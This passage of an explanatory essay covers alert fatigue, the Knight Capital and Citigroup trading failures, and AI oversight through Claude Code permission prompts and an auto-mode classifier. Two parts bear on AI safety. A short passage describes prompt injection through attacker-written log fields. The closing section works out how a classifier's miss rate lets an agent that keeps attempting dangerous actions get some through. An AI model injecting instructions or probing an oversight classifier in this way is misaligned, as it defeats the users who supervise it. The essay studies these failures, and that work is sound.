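| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |

The guide classifies up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance as manageable. In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion.

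For one analyst, 1,009 alerts a day means one every 86 seconds, a rate between the guide's two worst ratings. The best rating starts at 144 a day, which would fill all of a security analyst's time at ten minutes each. Plant operators have other work to do, but many of their alarms take much less than ten minutes. Google's limit of two incidents per shift is much lower because each incident takes hours. A limit on the number of alerts therefore needs an estimate of how much work each one takes. The limit also doesn't measure precision, so a plant could meet the strictest norm in the table even if all its alarms were false.

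### The cry-wolf effect

The cost rule also assumes that the person will respond. But someone who has opened a hundred false alarms is less likely to take the next alert seriously, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding computer task while alarms went off, and varied the share of alarms that were genuine. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to that share, so when half of the alarms were genuine, they answered roughly half. The other 10% answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

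Those 10% had the better strategy under the cost rule. If alarms look alike and one is worth answering, they all are. Someone who answers only a quarter of them because a quarter are genuine will miss three-quarters of the real problems and still spend time on false ones.

Because of this effect, analysts can find fewer attacks with a more sensitive detector. If they matched their responses to a precision of 0.9%, they would open about one in 112 alerts and find a real attack about once every 12 days, even though the detector flags nine a day. If the company made the detector stricter, so that it caught six of the ten daily attacks and raised only six false alarms, analysts would open half of the alerts and find three attacks a day. The laboratory alarms were far more reliable than 0.9%, so these figures are only an illustration, but a milder form of the effect would still favor the stricter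 detector.

Experienced staff don't always behave like the students. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect among working air traffic controllers. They examined 495 alerts warning that two aircraft were getting too close, and 45% were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they didn't ignore genuine ones or respond more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came, because they can see the traffic on their own screens and don't depend on alerts to spot a conflict. Security analysts usually have no such independent view, so they may behave more like the students.

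When Axelsson wrote, nobody had run such experiments on people who answer intrusion alerts. He relied on research in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device once half of its alarms are false. He also repeated a piece of security lore from a 1948 source, that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during opening hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Attackers can also benefit from this without planning to. The blog post *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014) compares Target with Neiman Marcus, another retailer, where hackers set off almost 60,000 alarms that the staff took for false ones.

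### True but harmless alerts

Analysts disagree about whether false alarms are their main problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people working in security operations centers (SOCs). Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, and four did not. But Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed SOC workers who did not consider false alarms a significant issue.

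Part of the disagreement may be about what "false" means. Alahmadi and colleagues then interviewed 21 practitioners at seven centers and found that most of the alerts these practitioners called false positives were "benign triggers", correct detections of events that had an innocent explanation. For example, a rule may correctly report that a computer runs a version of Java with a known security flaw, but the company already knows this and keeps that version because an older system needs it.

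This is a fair defense of the detectors, but it helps the analysts much less, since a benign trigger takes just as long to check and adds just as much to the cry-wolf effect. A vendor that tests its product on known attacks and known harmless files may measure few errors, while the analysts who use it see almost nothing but useless alerts. In the cost rule, p has to be the probability that an alert needs a person, since an alert can correctly report an old version of Java without needing one.

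The distinction matters most when a company tries to reduce the number of alerts. If a rule matches the wrong files, the vendor can rewrite it for every customer. To stop a benign trigger, someone has to configure the software for the particular company, for instance by turning off the Java alert on that one computer. But then the alert won't appear if an intruder exploits the flaw there. Updating the older system would remove both the alert and the danger, but the analysts seldom have the authority to order that.

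Senior managers passed on Alahmadi and colleagues' survey and arranged the interviews, so the participants were not a random sample, and five of the seven centers sold monitoring to other companies. The study is better evidence of how analysts work than of how often their alerts are wrong. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts want alerts to include an explanation and context about the company, and "malware.binary" had neither. They also noted that some centers judge analysts by the number of cases they close, which rewards them for dismissing alerts quickly.

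*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested analysts' decisions directly by showing 12 employees of one security operations center real alarms from their own workplace and asking whether each pointed to a true security problem. The analysts were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct reason. With only 12 people from one center, the percentage is rough. Its meaning also depends on the mix of alarms, since someone who calls every alarm harmless will score 83% if 83% of them are harmless. The poor explanations matter whatever the mix, because a team that receives an alert from another, as Minneapolis did from Bangalore, needs the reason for the suspicion as much as the verdict.

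### Language models that sort the alerts

Security companies now offer language models that read the alerts first. If a model correctly dismissed 95% of the 1,000 false alerts in the earlier example and wrongly dismissed 10% of the nine true ones, about 58 alerts would remain, eight of them true. A person could check them all in under ten hours, so the analyst who found 1.3 attacks a day by opening alerts at random would have time to examine eight. However, the model would also dismiss nearly one true alert a day, which no person would ever see.

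For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners who had used language models, from 17 organizations. Most valued the models for repetitive work, such as writing reports and summarizing threat news, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. They said the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the particular organization. Analysts need that knowledge of the organization to recognize a benign trigger. As the practitioners handed more work to the models, they worried less about false alarms and more about attacks going unnoticed because people had come to rely on the models' verdicts.

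These are opinions, not measurements of how well the models sort alerts. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, and the models improved a great deal in that time. Better models may not remove the main objection, though, because the participants blamed the shortcomings less on the models than on their organizations' lack of preparation and people's tendency to trust the output too much. Many expected to adopt the models anyway, because competition left them little choice.

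A team can measure the misses by having a person check a random sample of the alerts the model dismissed. In the example above, though, the model dismisses about 951 alerts a day and only one of them is a real attack, so an analyst who checks 50 a day will find a missed attack about once every three weeks. Planting known attacks among the alerts is a faster way to measure misses, but it only covers the kinds of attack somebody thought to plant.

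Relying on an average miss rate also means assuming that the model's mistakes are accidental. An intruder who discovers what the model dismisses can use the same method again. Intruders can also sometimes write part of what the model reads, since file names and the usernames entered in failed logins end up in the logs. Thurner and colleagues left such attacks off the list of risks they showed participants, but the participants kept bringing up one of them, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model follows as an instruction.

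## Knight Capital, 2012: warnings that were not treated as alerts

Knight Capital was a large US brokerage that carried out about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, faulty software at the firm traded shares that no customer had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

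### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders, split each one into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, had been idle since 2003, but Knight had left the code on its servers. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each customer order and stopped the program once the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would send orders endlessly if anything switched it on.

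In 2012, Knight rewrote part of SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors that was due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated it. Knight began installing the new code in stages on July 27, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

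In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, Varma considers the untested change of 2005 the biggest failure and the missing second check in 2012 perhaps the least serious. That ranking is reasonable for preventing this particular fault, but a firm that keeps changing its software will sometimes install a faulty version, and then someone or something must notice in time.

### The 97 emails

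Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system responded to some customers' orders for the early session by sending automatic emails to a group of Knight staff. Each email mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by 9:30, about one every 55 seconds. The faulty installation caused both the emails and the later losses, though the early orders themselves did not cause the losses.

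Nobody acted on the emails, although they arrived in real time and named the right system. Knight had not designed them as alerts, which go to someone who is expected to act, and its staff generally did not read them when they came in. The emails were logged messages, which record an event for anyone who may want to look it up.

Because the emails went to a group, each recipient could assume that a colleague would deal with them. The SEC describes no requirement for anyone to acknowledge an email, and no second person who would be told if the first did nothing. Knight had set no number of errors at which the matter became urgent, so the 97th email went out in the same way as the first. Nobody at Knight was responsible for evaluating the emails, whereas Target says that a team there evaluated the alert and decided not to act.

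The wording may also have hidden the danger. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so a message that it was disabled could have seemed reassuring. To recognize the danger, a reader had to know that the new installation should have removed Power Peg from SMARS altogether.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made these messages part of its monitoring. The engineer John Allspaw objected to this style of reasoning in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap. He argued that a regulator only has to point out the gap between how work is supposed to be done and how people actually do it, but someone who wants to learn from an accident also has to understand why the staff's actions made sense to them at the time, and will never have the complete picture.

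The objection has some force here, because the SEC does not report how many such emails Knight received on an ordinary morning. If there were usually hundreds, 97 would not have stood out. Paging someone for every message would have meant 97 pages in an hour and a half, which would have taught people to ignore them. A single page for the first error that mentioned a retired function, in the week of a new installation, would have been easier to take seriously.

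Even without hindsight, Knight had good reason to check the warnings. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. By the cost rule for security alerts, a check that costs $1,000 and might avert a loss of that size is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 7,500.

### 45 minutes of trading

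When the market opened, seven of the servers handled the new program's orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending out orders for customers whose original orders were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that those orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares, at a rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second. (The SEC's order lists 4 million completed trades and "millions" of orders, while the SEC (2013) press release lists more than 4 million orders.) Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

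In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that the firm's purchases had pushed prices up, and that it apparently lost the money when it sold the overvalued shares at lower prices. Exchange officials reviewed trades in 140 stocks and canceled some in only six, where the price had moved by at least 30%, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*.

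### A limit with no connection to the orders

Senior staff at Knight soon noticed large positions building up at the market opening in what the firm called the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's total positions. The unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

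The limit failed because Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. PMON, the firm's main tool for watching risk, displayed positions after the trades had taken place. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so the person at the screen had to remember that this account's limit was $2 million. PMON also fell behind in heavy trading, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

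The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute that morning. At that pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce such a limit. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so staff who saw the total rising could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

Knight had a price control that kept an order from going more than 9.5% beyond the best market price at the time SMARS received the order. But the fault was in the number of orders, and the control did not apply to orders received before the market opened, including these 212.

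Knight already had automatic stops in one of its trading groups, where strategies shut themselves down when they exceeded profit and loss limits. After the test-data loss in October 2011, Knight changed the system responsible so that it would stop quoting after a single trade, but did not consider whether its other systems needed something similar. Compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls earlier that year, mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that each worked as intended. That kind of review can't find a missing control, and PMON could pass it because Knight had never designed PMON to block orders.

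### The repair that activated more of the old code

The exchange also noticed the trouble and first called Knight at about 9:35 a.m., according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Knight's traders and supervisors had difficulty locating the problem in their systems. Bloomberg News reported that the staff went through eight sets of software before they found it. Meanwhile, the emails in their inboxes contained the names of the router and the old function.

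At some point, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This restored the previous version, which contained Power Peg, so more customer orders activated Power Peg on those servers. An engineer at an online service would probably have restored the previous version too.

The SEC found that this made the problem worse, but didn't say when the change was made or how much it cost. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, compared trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. One would expect a peak this late if the repair spread the fault to more servers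 around that time. But new customer orders or other traders reacting to the price swings could also have caused it, so the figures don't show how much of the loss came from the repair.

The technology team tried to find the cause while SMARS was still sending orders. It could have disconnected SMARS first, but Knight had no written procedure for such an incident. David Lauer, a former trader at a high-speed firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two of this would have surprised him. Other market insiders told them that executives typically have a simple command that halts trading immediately.

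It is unclear from the reports whether Knight had such a command or who finally ended the trading. The Journal's unnamed sources said the exchange called several times and then decided to shut the firm off. The SEC's order mentions only that Knight stopped sending orders. Either way, several people knew about the problem within minutes, but this had no effect on the orders for most of an hour.

### The cost of a slow response

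Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, the firm would have lost about $50 million even if someone had stopped the system after five minutes.

The true rate varied, however, and was probably much lower at the start, because trading volume was still close to normal in the first minute. The loss on each share probably grew as well, because Knight's own orders kept moving prices against it. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that prices rose about 4% in the stocks Knight bought heavily, fell about 4% in those it sold heavily, and took a day to recover.

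Suppose, as a simple model, that Knight bought shares at a steady pace, that each purchase raised the price by the same small amount, and that Knight later sold everything at the original price. Doubling the time would then double both the number of shares and the average overpayment per share, so the loss would be four times as large. The table compares this model with the constant rate of loss, with both reaching $460 million after 45 minutes.

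| Time until trading stops | Loss at a constant rate | Loss if it grows with the square of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $6 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $23 million |
| 30 minutes | $307 million | $204 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

The second column of losses is an illustration, and it leaves out costs such as the discount at which Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares from Knight. But it is probably the more accurate column for the first few minutes, and it makes the failure to stop early look worse. Knight had survived a loss of $7.5 million the year before, so it could have survived a loss of $6 million. In both columns, the loss after half an hour is ruinous for a firm whose revenue in the previous quarter was $289 million.

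A person can be the last safeguard only if the firm can bear the losses during the whole response, from the first sign of trouble until the system stops. If Knight could bear another $7.5 million, it had about 44 seconds at the constant rate and a little under six minutes in the other model. Someone already watching the market, with a stop button and permission to use it, might have stopped the system within the longer limit, but someone who first had to answer a page almost certainly would not have, since the median company in incident.io's benchmark needed most of that time just to produce a first message from a person.

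Knight needed an automatic stop to hold the 33 Account to $2 million, because no person could have stopped the trading within about a second. Before 9:30, though, Knight could have relied on a person to deal with the same fault. The SEC mentions no losses from the fault before then, and an engineer paged at 8:01 would have had 89 minutes to find the eighth server or take it out of service.

### What the SEC said was missing

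The SEC based its case on the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their direct connection to the exchanges. It found that Knight should have linked firm-wide limits on capital at risk to order entry, so that orders stopped when the firm exceeded a limit. It also found that Knight needed a check at the last point before orders left for the market, such as a control that compares the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it.

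Such a comparison needs little judgment, unlike most of the thresholds described so far. If a customer asks for 100 shares and the router buys 200 for them, it has made a mistake, however busy the market is. Knight's system already had the necessary information, since one part had recorded that the customers' orders were complete.

The SEC also found that a check of the installation by a second technician, had a written rule required one, could have revealed the missed server, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that its counter no longer worked. It found too that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With such guidance, they could have acted before they understood the fault.

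Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about what it had lost every 70 seconds on average. It also accepted a censure, an order not to violate the rules again, and a requirement to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The case was the SEC's first under the Market Access Rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale noted that the SEC's order was specific to Knight's facts, but advised other brokers to consider whether their own controls were adequate.

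By then, the accident had ended Knight's independence. Within a week of it, investors put in $400 million and took most of the company, and in July 2013 Knight merged with Getco, another trading firm. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* reports that the merged company told clients it had added automatic alerts, an "Emergency Response Center" and controls that shut down trading at preset thresholds.

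### The case against a simple kill switch

At an SEC roundtable in October 2012, the industry discussed a second line of defense, a switch at the exchange that would cut off a broker whose trading passed a preset threshold. Many participants were wary of it. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, reported in its summary, *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, that panelists wanted several layers of thresholds, and time for communication and explanation before the switch cut a broker off. MacSweeney reported in *It's Time to Get Serious About Software Testing, Says SEC Roundtable* that Anna Ewing of Nasdaq warned against thinking of the switch as a "big red easy button".

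A mistaken halt would strand the orders of a broker's customers and leave the broker with positions it could not adjust. For Knight, though, the direct cost would have been small compared with the cost of the faulty trading. Revenue of $289 million in a quarter is about $12,000 for each minute the market is open, so a mistaken ten-minute halt of the entire firm would have cost about $120,000 in revenue. The faulty trading cost more than that every second, on average. Even if angry customers had made the halt ten times as expensive, it would have cost only as much as about seven seconds of faulty trading.

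Giving a firm time to explain is harder to defend in a case like Knight's. The exchange called Knight more than once, and the people who answered could not explain what was happening. A warning call makes sense at a lower threshold, while the losses are still small, but at a higher threshold the control has to stop the orders without waiting for an answer.

How a limit measures exposure matters as much as how high it is set. In a letter to the SEC, the Industry Working Group of exchanges, brokers and investors proposed that each exchange track every member's "Peak Net Notional Exposure". Knight's unwanted purchases and sales were almost equal in value. At the end of the 45 minutes, its exposure from the fault was only about $350 million if purchases in one stock offset sales in another, but $6.65 billion if the positions in each stock are added up without offsetting.

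## Citigroup, 2022: warnings that a trader could dismiss

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two warnings appeared on the trader's screen before anything reached the market. The trader clicked through both and canceled the order 14 minutes later, after the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Unlike Knight's warnings, which went to a group of people who did not have to read them, Citigroup's went to the trader who had made the mistake, and the order could not continue until the trader responded.

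Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order almost minute by minute, while the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of problems with the firm's trading controls. Citigroup did not dispute the findings, according to an FCA press release (2024).

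### The wrong field

A trade with a client had exposed Citigroup to a fall in share prices, so the trader wanted to offset part of that risk by selling a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system.

PTE had one field for the dollar value of a basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created a basket worth about 7,600 times the intended value, made up of 349 share orders in 13 countries.

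The trader did check the size. A field called "Value at Benchmark" normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, which would have shown the mistake at once. But its data feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader looked only at this one. A blank field would have been safer, because the trader would have had to look elsewhere.

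### 711 messages in one window

At 08:56, PTE opened a window titled "Trade Limit Warning". It contained 711 messages and showed 18 lines at a time, so the trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read them all.

The messages came from two kinds of limit. A soft block halts an order until the user dismisses the warning. A hard block is a refusal that the user cannot override. These were PTE's main limits for orders going to Citigroup's trading algorithms:

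| What PTE measured | Soft block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one share order | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Number of shares in one order | Not given | 200 million |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | 30% | None |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | None |

Of the 711 messages, 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft. The 65 hard blocks applied to only 58 share orders, presumably because seven orders broke both hard limits. PTE canceled those 58 orders, worth $248 billion, without needing the trader's agreement.

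The window had two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings". The trader clicked the second without scrolling down, which dismissed all 646 soft blocks at once.

The most useful message should have been the one about the whole basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount. Because of the missing market data, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the total value of a basket.)

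PTE then opened a much shorter window, "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion in total, and the trader clicked "OK".

### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

The notices give several figures for the order's size because each system it passed through stopped part of it. The order went from PTE to CitiSmart, which runs the firm's trading algorithms.

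| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused by CitiSmart on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The $255 billion that the FCA describes as blocked is the $248 billion that PTE stopped plus the $7 billion that CitiSmart refused.

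The algorithm was designed to sell the $189 billion in small pieces over the rest of the day, so the full order never reached the market. When the trader canceled it at 09:10:30, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, or 0.7% of the total, spread across 283 of the 284 orders.

Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss. The slow algorithm probably helped limit the loss, as did the automatic suspensions, which Knight's order router lacked.

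### What the hard blocks stopped and missed

PTE's hard blocks stopped 56% of the order's value without needing anyone's attention. The law firm Linklaters says in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that automated systems blocked 95%. That is about right if the orders that CitiSmart suspended count as blocked. No other employee stopped any of the order before the trader did.

The percentages make the controls look more effective than they were, because the order was so large. The 42 orders that CitiSmart never suspended were worth 424 times what the trader wanted to sell.

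The $2 billion limit was far too high for a basket like this one. The average share order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000, so an order 10,000 times too large could still pass. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days later.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a limit on the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the incident, but the firm had never installed it in London. The FCA found that this limit would have stopped the entire order. A hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading would also have stopped it, and PTE already applied that block to orders that bypassed the algorithms. Citigroup added both controls on May 13.

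A trader who meant to sell $500,000 of the same index but typed the figure into the wrong field would create a $3.8 billion basket, which would still pass the new $4 billion limit on total value. Stopping much of it might again depend on someone taking the soft blocks seriously.

Citigroup's existing limits could also have stopped the order if PTE had canceled the whole basket when any part of it hit a hard block. Instead, PTE removed 58 orders and let the trader send the rest. The basket was supposed to follow an index, so without those shares it would have been a poor hedge even at the right size.

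### The staff who were watching

Citigroup also had people monitoring trades as they happened. The Algorithmic Service Desk normally watched the firm's own orders in CitiSmart, but it was short of staff, with a position that had been vacant for a year. At 08:48 it handed its work to the Electronic Execution desk because of scheduled leave. That desk usually looked after orders from outside clients.

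Eight minutes later, 284 alerts arrived there within six seconds. Each reported an order above $25 million, and the monitoring screen showed that all the orders came from one desk and one trader. The alerts did not stop anything. The person covering could have called the trader, but did not escalate the alerts or the suspensions that followed.

As prices fell, clients began asking the Electronic Execution desk what was happening. Its staff called other trading desks and checked the newswires, although the evidence was on their own monitoring system. They did not learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager told them, after the trader had canceled the order.

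Another team monitored for disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts that CitiSmart raised when it suspended orders for exceeding message-rate limits, so the team saw only a small part of the problem. The team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, when they opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. The screen showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, and it was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and cancelled the order after several attempts.

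Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. At that pace, it would have passed the intended $58 million after roughly 34 seconds, too soon for a monitor to prevent the mistake altogether. If someone had reached the trader and the trader had canceled the order by 09:00, the sales would have stopped at about $340 million, a quarter of the final amount.

CitiSmart could also suspend trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. The threshold was 5% until March 2020, when the Electronic Execution desk raised it to 15% because of market turmoil at the start of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On May 2, this control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators concluded that it would have suspended more orders at 5%, and Citigroup restored that level within days.

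### Earlier warnings and the fines

The PRA found that Citigroup had several earlier chances to notice these weaknesses. In May 2018, a client asked the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the alert about the purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not see the alert about the sale until after the closing auction. Buying without selling pushed up the price and cost Citigroup $2.7 million. The monitoring tool had not linked the two alerts or ranked them by size, so staff worked through them in order.

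In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in its European share-trading business monitored whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks, including those in PTE. The auditors warned that mistaken orders could get through and disrupt the market. The compliance team raised the same problem in October.

That November, a trader on the desk involved in the 2022 incident dismissed a PTE warning about price limits and sent the orders. The warning reflected a real problem, because a software update had wrongly applied the limits to the firm's own trades. The loss was minor, but the trader told the firm this warning appeared often.

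Citigroup also had trouble keeping its controls in place. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed a maximum order value in another system about 985 times without the required approval, although only 31 of those changes raised the limit. In May 2021, a software bug produced more than a million orders for one stock at about 600 a second. An earlier change had accidentally turned off the check for duplicate orders, so no alert appeared, and the exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did.

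The PRA criticized Citigroup's controls in its annual feedback in 2019, 2020 and 2021. According to the PRA's notice, the firm fixed a significant majority of the problems that its own auditors and compliance staff had found during that period. But many of those fixes had little to do with a mistyped basket, and the London desk still lacked the one limit that would have stopped it.

The regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling, with £33.9 million imposed by the PRA and £27.8 million by the FCA. The FCA based its fine on what the London desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its basket limit. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

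### Why the trader could miss so many warnings

The soft blocks detected the mistake. The intended basket of $58 million was below the $100 million basket limit, and no single order in it could plausibly have reached $50 million. The number of messages was therefore strong evidence that something was wrong.

PTE used the same window for routine problems and for an order 7,600 times too large. It mixed hard and soft blocks in one list, and one click dismissed all the soft blocks. A line at the top showing that 58 orders exceeded a limit nobody could override would have been much harder to mistake for a routine warning.

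Linklaters suggests the one-click design may have trained traders to dismiss warnings. The trader's comments in 2020 support this, though the notices do not report how often the window appeared or how many of its warnings were useful. Citigroup could have learned more by monitoring the overrides, as its auditors had recommended.

The FCA criticized PTE for letting traders override the warnings without scrolling through them. Forcing traders to scroll would probably have done little by itself, because people who want to get on with their work can scroll through 40 screens without reading them, as they do with a website's terms and conditions.

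Even a clear summary might not have been enough. The final confirmation was short and gave the value as about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK". The notices do not explain why. The trader may have already checked the value and seen this window as a formality.

PTE let the trader who had made the mistake decide alone whether the warnings mattered. Citigroup could have required a colleague to approve any basket above, say, $1 billion. The colleague would not have had the trader's false reassurance, and the check would have briefly delayed only a few large orders. The threshold would have to be high enough to keep these requests rare, or the colleague would soon approve them by habit too.

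### Permission prompts in coding agents

The permission prompts in Claude Code are also soft blocks, since each holds an action until the user responds. They ask about one action at a time, which avoids a long list like Citigroup's, but reading many separate prompts takes time. If PTE had shown its 711 messages separately and the trader had spent five seconds on each, reading them would have taken almost an hour.

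Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, the setting in which a classifier replaces most prompts. Anthropic put the rate at 97% in August 2026. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, but Anthropic's testers also approved most of the planted dangerous ones.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some system commands in advance. Some of these rules allow almost any command because they approve anything run through a programming language's interpreter. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules so that they cannot bypass the classifier. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

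Experienced users rely more on stopping Claude than on approving its actions beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

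Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action before Claude takes it, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start. Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. People interrupted most often (32%) to give Claude missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

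Citigroup's trader wrongly approved the order when it was only a number on a screen, but stopped it after seeing its effect on the firm's position. Stopping it limited the damage only because the algorithm was selling slowly. A database deletion may finish before anyone can interrupt it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, but it used Claude to classify them and could not see everything its customers' systems did.

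Someone also has to be watching an agent to interrupt it. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Claude can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

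Auto mode calls the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Harmless work should rarely reach either limit. The classifier mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent would need to take about 5,000 of them to collect 20 mistaken blocks. Three in a row would be extremely unlikely if the mistakes were independent, but an agent that keeps trying variations of the same harmless command could reach that limit much sooner.

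The limits give less protection against an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the classifier's miss rate in Anthropic's test, the classifier would block all of the first three attempts only 57% of the time. In the other 43% of cases, at least one dangerous action would go ahead before the user got a call.

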